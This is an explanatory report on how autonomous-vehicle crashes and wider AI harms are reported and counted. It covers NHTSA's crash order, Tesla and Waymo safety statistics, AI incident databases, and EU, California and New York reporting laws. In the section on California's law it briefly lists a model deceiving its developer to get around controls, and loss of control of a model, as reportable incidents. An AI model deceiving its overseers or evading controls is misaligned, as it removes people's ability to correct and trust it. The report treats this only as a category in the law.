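In June 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. A company must report a sufficiently serious crash on a public road if the driving automation system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) extends this to failed attempts to switch the system on. The duty begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the facts. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

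Companies at first had one day to report the worst crashes. Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, describe an amendment that allowed five days for less serious ones. Then, in December 2024, Reuters reported that Donald Trump's transition team wanted to scrap the reporting rule, which Tesla disliked. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, was one of Trump's closest advisers at the time. NHTSA kept the order but eased it, as the law firm Sidley explains in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. These rules have applied since 16 June 2025:

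| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Automated driving system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Only property damage | No report | Report the next month, with exceptions for some minor damage |

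Before the change, companies also had to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle needed towing.

The order lasts until April 2028, but NHTSA also needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the reports. The last approval was for three years from March 2023, so in May 2026 the agency applied to reinstate it. In that application, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA lists 106 companies under the order and plans to make it a permanent regulation. It rejected a request to drop Level 2 systems from the order, because reports on them had informed numerous investigations. Consumer Reports told the agency that mandatory reporting remained essential.

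### Why Tesla files most of the reports

Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, found 3,763 Tesla crashes in the Level 2 data by July 2026, about 85% of the industry's total. There were 207 in May, the most in any month so far and more than in all of 2021.

ArenaEV reports that Tesla's defenders attribute the rise to more Teslas on the road and more use of FSD. Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor and a frequent critic of Tesla, partly agrees, writing in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026) that Tesla probably has more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker. The rule change can't explain the rise, because NHTSA had narrowed the definition of a reportable crash a year earlier. But the order doesn't require companies to disclose their mileage, so the federal data can't show whether Tesla's crash rate has gone up or down. NHTSA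 has declined to ask for mileage in these reports. It describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare products.

Tesla's cars also send the company crash data automatically, which makes comparisons with other carmakers even harder. Suppose two carmakers' Level 2 systems are each on during 500 reportable crashes. The first company's cars transmit data after a crash, and it reports 475. The second hears about a crash only if an owner complains and mentions the system, and it reports 50. The first company appears nearly ten times as dangerous because it knows about more of its crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers about this problem.

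Tesla doesn't learn of every crash involving its cars. NHTSA's investigators found in 2024 that the company mostly receives data when an airbag or similar restraint has deployed, and only if the car has a signal and its antenna survives. In August 2025 the agency opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had filed months late. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

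The reports also depend on companies being honest. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine.

Tesla withholds much of the information in its crash reports from the public. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was somewhere the system was designed to work, and the written account of the crash. According to Lambert, Tesla has blacked out 99.9% of its written accounts, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota have hidden almost none of theirs.

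Lambert has been matching these reports to local news stories using the place, time, car model and the fact that someone died. In Vineland, New Jersey, a Tesla crossed the median and killed Phillip Eastman, a 68-year-old youth hockey coach. The police said only that the driver had lost control, but Electrek found that Tesla had told NHTSA that a driver-assistance system was verified as engaged. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further matches.

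This work is useful because a relative or a local reporter might otherwise never learn that the system was on, but it can't establish that the system failed. A driver could switch Autopilot off, drive for 25 seconds and then crash, and Tesla would still have to report it. Some early reports are also wrong. According to CBS News' *11 more people killed in crashes involving automated-tech vehicles*, ten of the 11 deaths in federal data released in October 2022 involved Teslas and one involved a Ford pickup, but Ford later found that the truck didn't have the system.

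### 772 deaths, or 65

Tesla Deaths publishes two totals side by side, one for deaths in crashes involving any Tesla and one for deaths tied to Autopilot. In November 2024 the totals were 614 and 51. By the 27 November 2025 update of its *Digital record of Tesla crashes resulting in death*, they had risen to 772 and 65, and two of the 65 deaths involved FSD.

The larger total covers deaths around the world, inside or outside the Tesla, whoever was at fault. One recent entry is for a driver in Arizona who died when another car hit the Tesla. Three columns then deal with Autopilot:

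- "AutoPilot claimed" records an allegation that Autopilot was on.
- "Reported in NHTSA SGO" shows whether the death appears in the federal reports.
- "Verified Tesla Autopilot Death" is for cases with stronger evidence, and the next column quotes it.

Federal investigations or expert testimony had verified 54 of the 65 deaths by October 2025. "Verified" means only that Autopilot was in use.

Tesla Deaths lists 772 deaths, about one in twelve of which is tied to Autopilot. The total is easy to confuse with the Autopilot count because it comes first, the site is called Tesla Deaths, and many people know Tesla mainly for cars that drive themselves.

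Even people who understand the larger total can misuse it. *How Many Deaths Does Tesla Consider Acceptable?*, a 2021 opinion piece in The Truth About Cars, used the site to argue that Tesla's Model S had nearly 160 times the death rate of the Chevrolet Bolt, another electric car. That comparison is fair only if someone has searched equally hard for deaths in Bolt crashes, and nobody seems to have done so.

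The total is also surprisingly small. Tesla says its American cars cover more than 30 billion miles a year under manual control. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be about 330 deaths a year in the United States alone. Tesla Deaths added 158 worldwide in a year. Teslas may well be safer than the average car, but the volunteers must also be missing many deaths because they depend on news coverage.

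### Ten times safer than what?

For years Tesla published the average number of miles between crashes. In the second quarter of 2024 it reported one crash for every 6.88 million miles with Autopilot, one for every 1.45 million miles in Teslas driven without it, and one for every 670,000 miles in the United States. Autopilot therefore looked about ten times as safe as the national average.

The national figure covers a much wider range of crashes, roads, cars and drivers. The table below adjusts for each in turn. The 18% in the second row is NHTSA's estimate of the share of police-reported crashes in which an airbag deploys. The other adjustments are invented but modest.

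| Adjustment to the national figure | Miles per crash | Autopilot's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 670,000 | 10.3 times |
| Definition of a crash: count only the 18% with an airbag deployment | 3.7 million | 1.8 times |
| Road type: highway drivers go 50% farther between crashes | 5.6 million | 1.2 times |
| Vehicle age: newer cars go another 15% farther | 6.4 million | 1.07 times |
| Driver age: drivers as old as Tesla's go another 10% farther | 7.1 million | 0.97 times |

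Most of the advantage disappears in the first step. Tesla counted a crash only if an airbag or another restraint deployed, while the national figure included many crashes that caused only minor damage. Drivers also used Autopilot mostly on highways, which have few junctions or pedestrians. The average American car is more than 12 years old and often lacks automatic emergency braking, and few Tesla owners are teenagers, who crash far more than other drivers. Autopilot would stay ahead or fall well behind depending on how large the adjustments for these differences are.

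In 2023, Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, compared crash rates for Teslas using Autopilot with those for Teslas using only active safety features, such as automatic braking. Autopilot's crash rate appeared to be 43% lower, but the gap shrank to 10% after he accounted for highway driving. Adjusting for drivers' ages raised the estimated Autopilot rate by 11%, which removed almost all of the remaining gap. Goodall had to use data on roads and drivers from other studies, so his result is rough.

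*Is Tesla Miscounting Crashes To Make Autopilot Seem Safer?*, in The Autopian, describes a different problem that Goodall later found. Tesla used to publish two crash rates for cars driven without Autopilot, one for cars with active safety features on and one for cars with them off. In January 2023 it merged the two groups and revised its past figures. It also said it had removed duplicates and crashes too mild to meet its threshold.

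A merged rate has to lie between the two original rates, closer to the rate of the group that drove more miles. If cars have 0.5 crashes per million miles with the safety features on and 1.0 with them off, a merged rate of 0.93 requires about six times as many miles with the features off as with them on. Goodall calculated in *Traffic Safety Research* that Tesla's revised figures required a ratio of at least 6.3. That is hard to believe, because the features are on by default and turning them off takes about seven button presses each trip.

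The revision made driving without Autopilot look more dangerous and Autopilot look better by comparison. Goodall considered whether Tesla had left out some data, but he couldn't establish what had happened and asked for a clearer account of Tesla's methods. His finding doesn't show that Tesla did it on purpose.

### Tesla's new method and Koopman's criticism

In November 2025 Tesla introduced a new safety page with a more detailed method. Tesla reported about 5 million miles between major collisions for FSD, compared with a US average of roughly 700,000. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, called the page "marketing puffery" and "not a serious safety analysis". He also argued that Tesla must have a good idea of how many people had died in crashes linked to FSD, if only from the lawsuits it receives.

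Tesla defends its method on the page. It now bases the national average on crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, because these are closer in severity to crashes in which an airbag deploys. It separates highways from other roads and acknowledges that its assumptions could push the US average up or down. But it relies mainly on a comparison between Teslas using FSD and Teslas that people drive themselves, and says this makes the benefit "clear and undeniable".

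Comparing Teslas with other Teslas is an improvement, since the cars are similar and send the same kind of data. But drivers choose when to use FSD, and if they turn it off in heavy rain or at an awkward junction, the manual miles will include more of the dangerous miles. The national comparison is even weaker. Towing and airbag deployment don't identify the same crashes, since a car with a smashed radiator may need towing even though no airbag went off. Federal data also don't give Tesla a matching split between highways and other roads, so Tesla assumes that the split in its own manually driven cars applies to every vehicle in the country.

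All of Tesla's FSD figures also come from cars with a human who can take over, so they can't show how safe the software would be without supervision. Tesla's executives have made claims that ignore this limit. A letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office cites the Tesla finance chief's reported claim that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and a chart in which Musk claimed "85% less crashes". Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) covered the dispute in June.

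Critics have also made unfair comparisons. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, had 14 crashes in its first 800,000 or so paid miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Electrek calculated that this was nearly four times the human crash rate, as Grzelewski (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*. But Electrek's human figure was Tesla's estimate for minor collisions, while the robotaxi reports can include even slighter bumps. The calculation also left out miles driven without a paying passenger. The robotaxis may still be worse than human drivers, particularly since most of those trips had a safety monitor on board, but 14 crashes counted under a different definition can't establish by how much.

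### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's safety is easier to measure than Tesla's because Waymo owns its taxis, knows every mile they drive without a human at the wheel, and must report even fairly minor crashes. Its researchers compare those crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities and on similar kinds of road. In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

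The result also depends on which crashes are counted. In an earlier paper covering 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury, but only about 55% fewer police-reported crashes of all kinds. NHTSA estimates that human drivers don't tell the police about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries. Comparing only crashes with serious injuries avoids much of this underreporting, but leaves far fewer crashes to compare.

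Waymo's researchers have a stake in the result, although they publish in peer-reviewed journals and release data that others can check. The insurer Swiss Re worked with them on a separate comparison using insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The injury figure is based on only two claims, both still open at the time, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

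It is much harder to show that an automated car causes fewer deaths. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below that of human drivers. A fleet with any deaths would have to drive many more. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is strong, and much better than anything Tesla has published for FSD, but the studies above are too small to show whether the cars also cause fewer deaths.

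### Investigations and the 2023 recall

NHTSA uses the reports mainly to decide which crashes to examine. Since 2016, it has opened nearly 50 special crash investigations into Teslas that may have been using driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). One concerns a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman.

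The investigation that led to the Autopilot recall began in August 2021, after Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes in 11 crashes. The order was six weeks old, and the agency already knew about those crashes. Later reports under the order gave investigators many more cases. Journalists also used the reports, and in June 2023 *The Washington Post* counted 736 crashes and 17 deaths since 2019. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Linked to Hundreds of Crashes and 17 Deaths* (2023) gives the same figures.

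NHTSA's investigators reviewed 956 crashes. They excluded 489 for reasons such as insufficient data, another vehicle being at fault, or Autopilot not being in use. Of the frontal crashes that remained, 109 had enough detail to show what the driver could have seen, and in 59 of them the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact. The investigators concluded that Autopilot made it too easy for drivers to stop paying attention.

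Tesla disagreed with that analysis but in December 2023 agreed to recall about 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. The remedy was a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update was good enough, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

The raw total could not have justified the recall, since half the crashes were unsuitable as evidence. NHTSA needed to find a defect, and a pattern of drivers failing to react to obvious hazards was enough. It did not have to show that Autopilot crashed more often than human drivers.

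In October 2024 the order led more directly to an investigation, which covered about 2.4 million Teslas. As with RotaShield, a few similar cases were enough to prompt action. NHTSA had found four reports of crashes with FSD on in fog, sun glare or airborne dust, and one of the crashes had killed a pedestrian.

### The Florida verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

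Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use the system on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

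The jurors could blame both McGee for looking away and Tesla for a product that made looking away easier, whereas investigators in NHTSA's crash causation survey had to pick one critical reason.

The public counts probably had little effect on the verdict. The crash happened two years before the Standing General Order, and the plaintiffs had detailed evidence about it, including car data that an expert recovered after Tesla had said it couldn't find them. Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, as the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reported. They argued that such large awards discourage useful innovation.

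## General databases of AI incidents

Crash trackers cover one kind of machine, and the law requires American companies to report crashes. Several groups have tried to keep a single record of harm from every kind of AI, including face recognition, hiring software, chatbots and faked videos. Few companies have to disclose such harms, so the people who run these databases rely mostly on the news.

### Who runs the four main databases

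The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, launched the AI Incident Database in November 2020. A newer non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, later took it over. Anyone can send in a news story, court filing or social media post, and human editors decide what to do with it. Mengesha and colleagues report that the editors had received 5,866 submissions by about May 2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Wei and Heim found that most of the top contributors came from civil society, and they think industry and government provide too little support.

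The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. It takes stories from a news platform called Event Registry and uses language models to pick out those that describe an *incident*, in which an AI system led to harm, or a *hazard*, in which an AI system could plausibly lead to it.

Charlie Pownall founded AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) as an independent project in 2019. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), people curate it by hand from public sources. It has a wider scope than the other databases because it includes controversies and simpler algorithms.

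The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs the AI Incident Tracker, which takes all its records from the AI Incident Database. The initiative's researchers use language models to sort the records by cause, type of risk and severity.

| Database | Source of entries | Who classifies them | Size in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Submissions, mostly news stories | Human editors | Incident numbers up to 1,618 by the end of July |
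| OECD monitor | Automatic news feed | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by about May |
| AIAAIC | Submissions and public sources | People | Probably at least 1,200 incidents |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | AI Incident Database | Language models | About 1,600 incidents |

The first figure comes from Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), and the last from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The AIAAIC figure is inferred from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). *Whose Risks Count?* pooled the first three databases, screened the OECD's entries for actual harm and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 came only from the OECD.

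The AI Incident Database and the MIT tracker use the same records, so finding a trend in both is not independent confirmation. The MIT labels are also rough. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test in which two researchers separately rated the severity of ten types of harm in each of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the pair's final, negotiated ratings at least that closely. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes the software as about as consistent with experts as two experts are with each other, but that offers little reassurance if experts agree this little. The team plans a larger test.

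### What the AI Incident Database lets in

Atherton and McGregor published a much longer second version of the database's editorial guide on 1 October 2026. They give editors five questions to ask about a submission:

1. Did a specific event happen, or a traceable series of events?
2. Was an AI system involved, even if nobody knows exactly which one?
3. Did the system help to cause the event?
4. Did someone or something suffer harm, or nearly suffer it?
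5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Editors use the but-for test to decide whether an AI system helped cause an event, asking whether the event would have happened without the system. A system can count as a cause if it failed to act, or if it worked as its makers intended but a criminal was using it. But if an ordinary security lapse leads a company to leak data it gathered for an AI project, editors exclude the leak because AI played no part in it.

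Editors seem to apply the test generously. One incident they added in 2026 involved a Florida couple whose puppy was missing. Scammers reportedly used an AI-generated picture of the dog to ask them for a vet's fee. Scammers targeted the owners of lost pets long before image generators existed, so something similar might have happened to this couple anyway. But the picture presumably made the story more convincing, and the guide's phrase "in substantially the same way" is vague enough to cover the case.

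*Near harm* means that the system started a chain of events that could easily have hurt someone, but something outside the system stopped it. A robot's dangerous movement counts if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because the built-in safeguard worked. A voice-cloning scam counts if a bank employee steps in just before the victim transfers the money.

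Atherton and McGregor also list material that editors should normally leave out:

- forecasts and thought experiments;
- general criticism of a product;
- errors that stayed inside testing or a private draft;
- demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited;
- ordinary outages, however many people they affect;
- stories in which AI is only a label or a company's line of business;
- aggregate claims that nobody can trace to identifiable events.

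These are presumptions, so a story on the list can still qualify if it documents a concrete harm. For example, a lawyer's draft with invented citations is not an incident until the lawyer files it in court. Editors can keep other material as an *issue*, an alleged harm that has yet to happen or come to light.

Under the presumption against aggregate claims, a careful study showing that hiring software disadvantages older applicants would normally count as an issue. One rejected applicant's lawsuit could count as an incident, even though the study might be much better evidence of harm.

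A *report* is a source document, such as an article or a court filing, and an *incident* is the editors' account of one event. An incident can have several reports, and editors normally add a later lawsuit, recall or apology to the existing incident. By March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026).

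This prevents a lot of double counting, but the resulting incidents vary greatly in size. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care and the government resigned. The scandal is one incident in the database, as is an Arizona graduation ceremony at which a name-reading system reportedly skipped some of the students. The total is therefore a very poor measure of how much harm people have suffered, though it is a fair measure of how many episodes the editors have processed.

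Editors record allegations without ruling on them, so they write "reportedly" or "allegedly" in the title when the facts are in dispute. Claims in a lawsuit remain allegations even after the company settles, unless it admits them. If a court or regulator finds a violation, editors can state that finding directly, and if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they should revise or remove the record. A small non-profit could hardly investigate every case. But "1,618 AI incidents" sounds like a count of established facts, and people who quote only the total leave out the qualifiers in the titles.

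### How the OECD's software sorts the news

Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event. The OECD then handles about 1,000 AI-related events a day in several steps:

1. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
2. The models label each article separately, and the commonest label wins. If two of three articles about an "incident" describe only a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
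3. Another model writes a title, summary and other details from three articles in different outlets.
4. The software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD's monitor gathers articles about an event for up to four days afterwards, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. It doesn't verify the articles. It also gives two different figures for the monitor's output, around 10 entries a day and an average of 30, which would add about 3,700 or 11,000 entries a year.

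Automation lets the monitor cover far more news each day than 123 volunteers could, and apply the same instructions to each story. However, some of its entries only report warnings. On 5 December 2026 the OECD monitor listed a speech in which the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned of catastrophic risks from AI. An entry from three days earlier covers a Swiss regulator's warning about cyberattacks, though according to its summary nobody had reported a specific incident. In September the monitor had listed the risk warnings in a stock market prospectus from the AI company Anthropic. Such warnings are hazards at most, so anyone who quotes the combined total of 14,530 as a count of harms is including entries in which nobody was hurt.

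The software can also reverse the definition of an incident. In one OECD entry, a language model labelled an event an incident because AI had prevented harm, and its explanation added "or prevention of harm" to the definition. Explanations in more recent entries mention a separate "Beneficial Use" label, so the OECD may have noticed the problem.

### One blocked ambulance, counted several ways

Atherton and McGregor illustrate their rules with a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. Something like this reportedly happened in March 2026, when a Waymo car obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Suppose that in another city a robotaxi holds up an ambulance for four minutes. Newspapers cover it the next day, a regulator opens an investigation three weeks later, and the patient's family sues after six months.

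The case passes all five of the AI Incident Database's questions. There was a specific event, an automated car caused it, and under the guide, interference with an emergency response is enough harm for an incident. Editors don't need to know whether the four minutes affected the patient. The regulator's notice and the lawsuit become further reports on the same incident, and editors can also list them as responses to it.

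If a police officer moved the car just before the ambulance arrived, the event would probably be a near harm, which still counts as an incident. If the car recognised the siren and moved itself, the event probably wouldn't count. If the same software blocked a second ambulance a month later, editors could record that as a *variant* of the first incident, meaning a distinct incident with the same system, similar causes and similar harm.

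The OECD's software would probably create one entry from the first day's news. If most of the articles said that the delay could have killed someone but apparently hadn't, the software might class the entry as a hazard. The investigation and the lawsuit fall outside the four-day window, so each could produce another entry, though the software might still merge these with the first. The OECD monitor's explanations also mention "complementary information" about responses to past incidents, a label that might keep the later stories out.

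AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The blocked ambulance fits this definition. The lawsuit doesn't look like a second sudden event, so AIAAIC would probably cover both in one entry.

| Method | Entries | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | 1 | Later stories join the first incident |
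| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 1 | It uses the AI Incident Database's incidents |
| AIAAIC | Probably 1 | One sudden event |
| OECD monitor | 1 to 3 | The software may or may not merge the later stories |
| Federal crash reports | 0 | The robotaxi didn't crash |

Adding up the entries in the four databases would count one blocked ambulance four to six times. Allmendinger and colleagues avoided this by counting later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original event.

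### Six filters between a harm and its entry

Most harms never reach a database at all. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm has to pass:

- **Detection:** the harm happens in a way that someone can notice.
- **Attribution:** someone recognises that AI was responsible.
- **Recording:** someone makes a record, and the record survives.
- **Disclosure:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
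- **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
- **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition.

A case must pass every filter to enter the database, so small disadvantages at each one compound quickly. If one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, 53% of cases get in. If another has a 50% chance at each, fewer than 2% do. Two equally common harms would appear in the database in a ratio of about 34 to 1.

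These databases are most likely to record harms that are sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, with victims who speak English and have the means to complain. A fatal crash that a regulator investigates is a good example. Cases of algorithmic bias that reach court are less likely to be recorded, because someone had to suspect the software and then afford a lawyer. As an example of the harms least likely to be recorded, Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. Each victim knows only that a lender refused them credit. No journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having noticed the pattern.

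Companies disclose little about AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies had told American investors, who are legally entitled to hear about important risks. For half of the incidents, the company mentioned that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next regular filing. Filings covered the risk type in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of cases of wider social harm, such as when changes to Google's search algorithms reportedly cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. This is roughly what one would expect, since the filings exist to protect investors, but it leaves journalists and victims to disclose nearly everything else.

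Which incidents a database records depends heavily on what its editors look for. Of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, at least 15 came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that he had noticed some faked election videos there and worked backwards through the local news. His search preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored. But Kosovo's share reflects his interest in the country, and a similar search elsewhere might well have found as many.

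Editors' time also limits how fast the count can grow. In December 2022, McGregor, Paeth and Lam predicted in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that generative AI would soon make the curve of incidents "vertical". The database had more than doubled over the previous year to slightly over 400 incidents, a rate of at least 17 new incidents a month. In the summer of 2026 the rate was about 49 a month. This threefold growth is modest given that the number of people using chatbots has gone from almost none to more than a billion. Harm per use may have fallen, but the small team's limited capacity to process cases has probably also slowed the count.

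New entries also include old cases. One added in 2026 was a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, which police allegedly made after a face recognition match. Any chart of 2021 incidents made before that case was added is now out of date.

### The editors' defence

The people who run the AI Incident Database do not present it as a complete count of AI harms. Atherton told TIME that all the world's reporting on these harms was "a fraction of the lived realities" of the people harmed. In the same article, Simon Mylius, an MIT researcher who works on incident data, criticized the database for grouping very different technologies together, which makes trends hard to see.

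Paeth and colleagues argue that some uncertainty is unavoidable however carefully people collect the records. Outside editors can't inspect the system, and the company may not know what happened either if a customer modified the model or nobody kept the logs. Even a legal duty to report wouldn't recover data that no longer exist. The but-for test also depends on what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe. They recommend continuing to collect records and marking what is uncertain, as people who report aviation and cybersecurity incidents have done for decades. One classification scheme in the database, for instance, separates "known" causes of a failure from "potential" ones.

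The comparison with aviation is only partly convincing. Air crash investigators can usually recover flight recorders and question the crew, and airlines share information about near misses, while the editors of AI databases mostly have newspaper articles. Wei and Heim point out that the databases often lack the details engineers would need to prevent the next failure. But a hospital or a bank can still learn from incomplete cases about a failure that has already happened to someone else, even if the cases aren't a representative sample.

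Mengesha and colleagues offer a different defence, that so many harms go unreported that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum for most types of harm. That seems right for fake citations in court filings, where the evidence is public and a judge has often confirmed the error. The argument is weaker where cause is in dispute, as with suicides after chatbot use, because some of the allegations may be wrong. A count of allegations can include cases that AI didn't cause and miss others that it did.

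### What companies must report by law

News-based databases would matter less if companies had to report harms to a public register. So far no law requires that, and the main reporting laws in Europe and the United States are much narrower.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, and in some cases their users | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Originally due in August 2026 |
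| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The EU's reporting duties apply to a *serious incident*. The definition, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't count. High-risk systems include software that employers use to choose job applicants and that banks use to assess credit, so Article 73 could in principle reveal some of the harms that news databases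 miss. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, so the duty to report their failures probably has little practical effect yet. The separate duty for the largest general-purpose models already applies.

California's law uses the term *critical safety incident* and lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make it work, that results in death or injury;
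- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last can apply before anyone is hurt. New York's original bill set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version takes its definition from California.

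These laws would miss nearly all the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Scams and impersonation were the largest group of new incidents between May and July 2026, accounting for 27 of 148. A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice doesn't have to report it, and the company whose software he used usually doesn't either. California's register wouldn't include the blocked ambulance either.

The reports that companies do file mostly stay with the authorities. EU companies report to national regulators or to the EU's AI Office, and Californian developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must produce an anonymised annual summary from 2027. That summary may become the first official American count of serious AI incidents, though it could be very short. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, particularly about security flaws that others could exploit. But Allmendinger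 and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The authorities already had those records, so making them more visible to investors seems to have reduced injuries by itself.

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to let users report problems and to report illegal content to the government, according to Wei and Heim. The rule is more about the content models generate than about injuries.

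### Who influenced the definitions

The best-documented influence of the AI Incident Database is on the OECD. McGregor and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the Responsible AI Collaborative was giving an OECD working group its views on how to define AI risks, and that the OECD's discussions had greatly influenced their own definitions. The resulting terms are similar. The database uses "incident" and "issue", and the OECD uses "incident" and "hazard". Paeth and colleagues planned in 2024 to bring "issue" into line with the OECD's "hazard", but the guide of October 2026 still uses "issue". The database's editors count near misses as incidents, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm.

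The OECD's definition of an incident shares several phrases with the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. If one borrowed from the other, the OECD probably borrowed from the EU, because the European Commission's first draft of the act used similar language in April 2021 and the OECD published its definition in May 2024. The shared wording therefore doesn't support the claim that the database influenced the act through the OECD.

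There is even less evidence that the AI Incident Database influenced the American laws. California's four categories look nothing like the database's broad definition, and New York adopted its definition from California, so the match between the two laws isn't evidence of the database's influence. Neither law defines "incident" on its own. In an appeal for sponsors, the database's operators describe it as "the foundational dataset informing what 'AI incident' means" and say their research has informed national and intergovernmental standards. The OECD work supports part of that claim, but it doesn't show that the database changed a reporting law.

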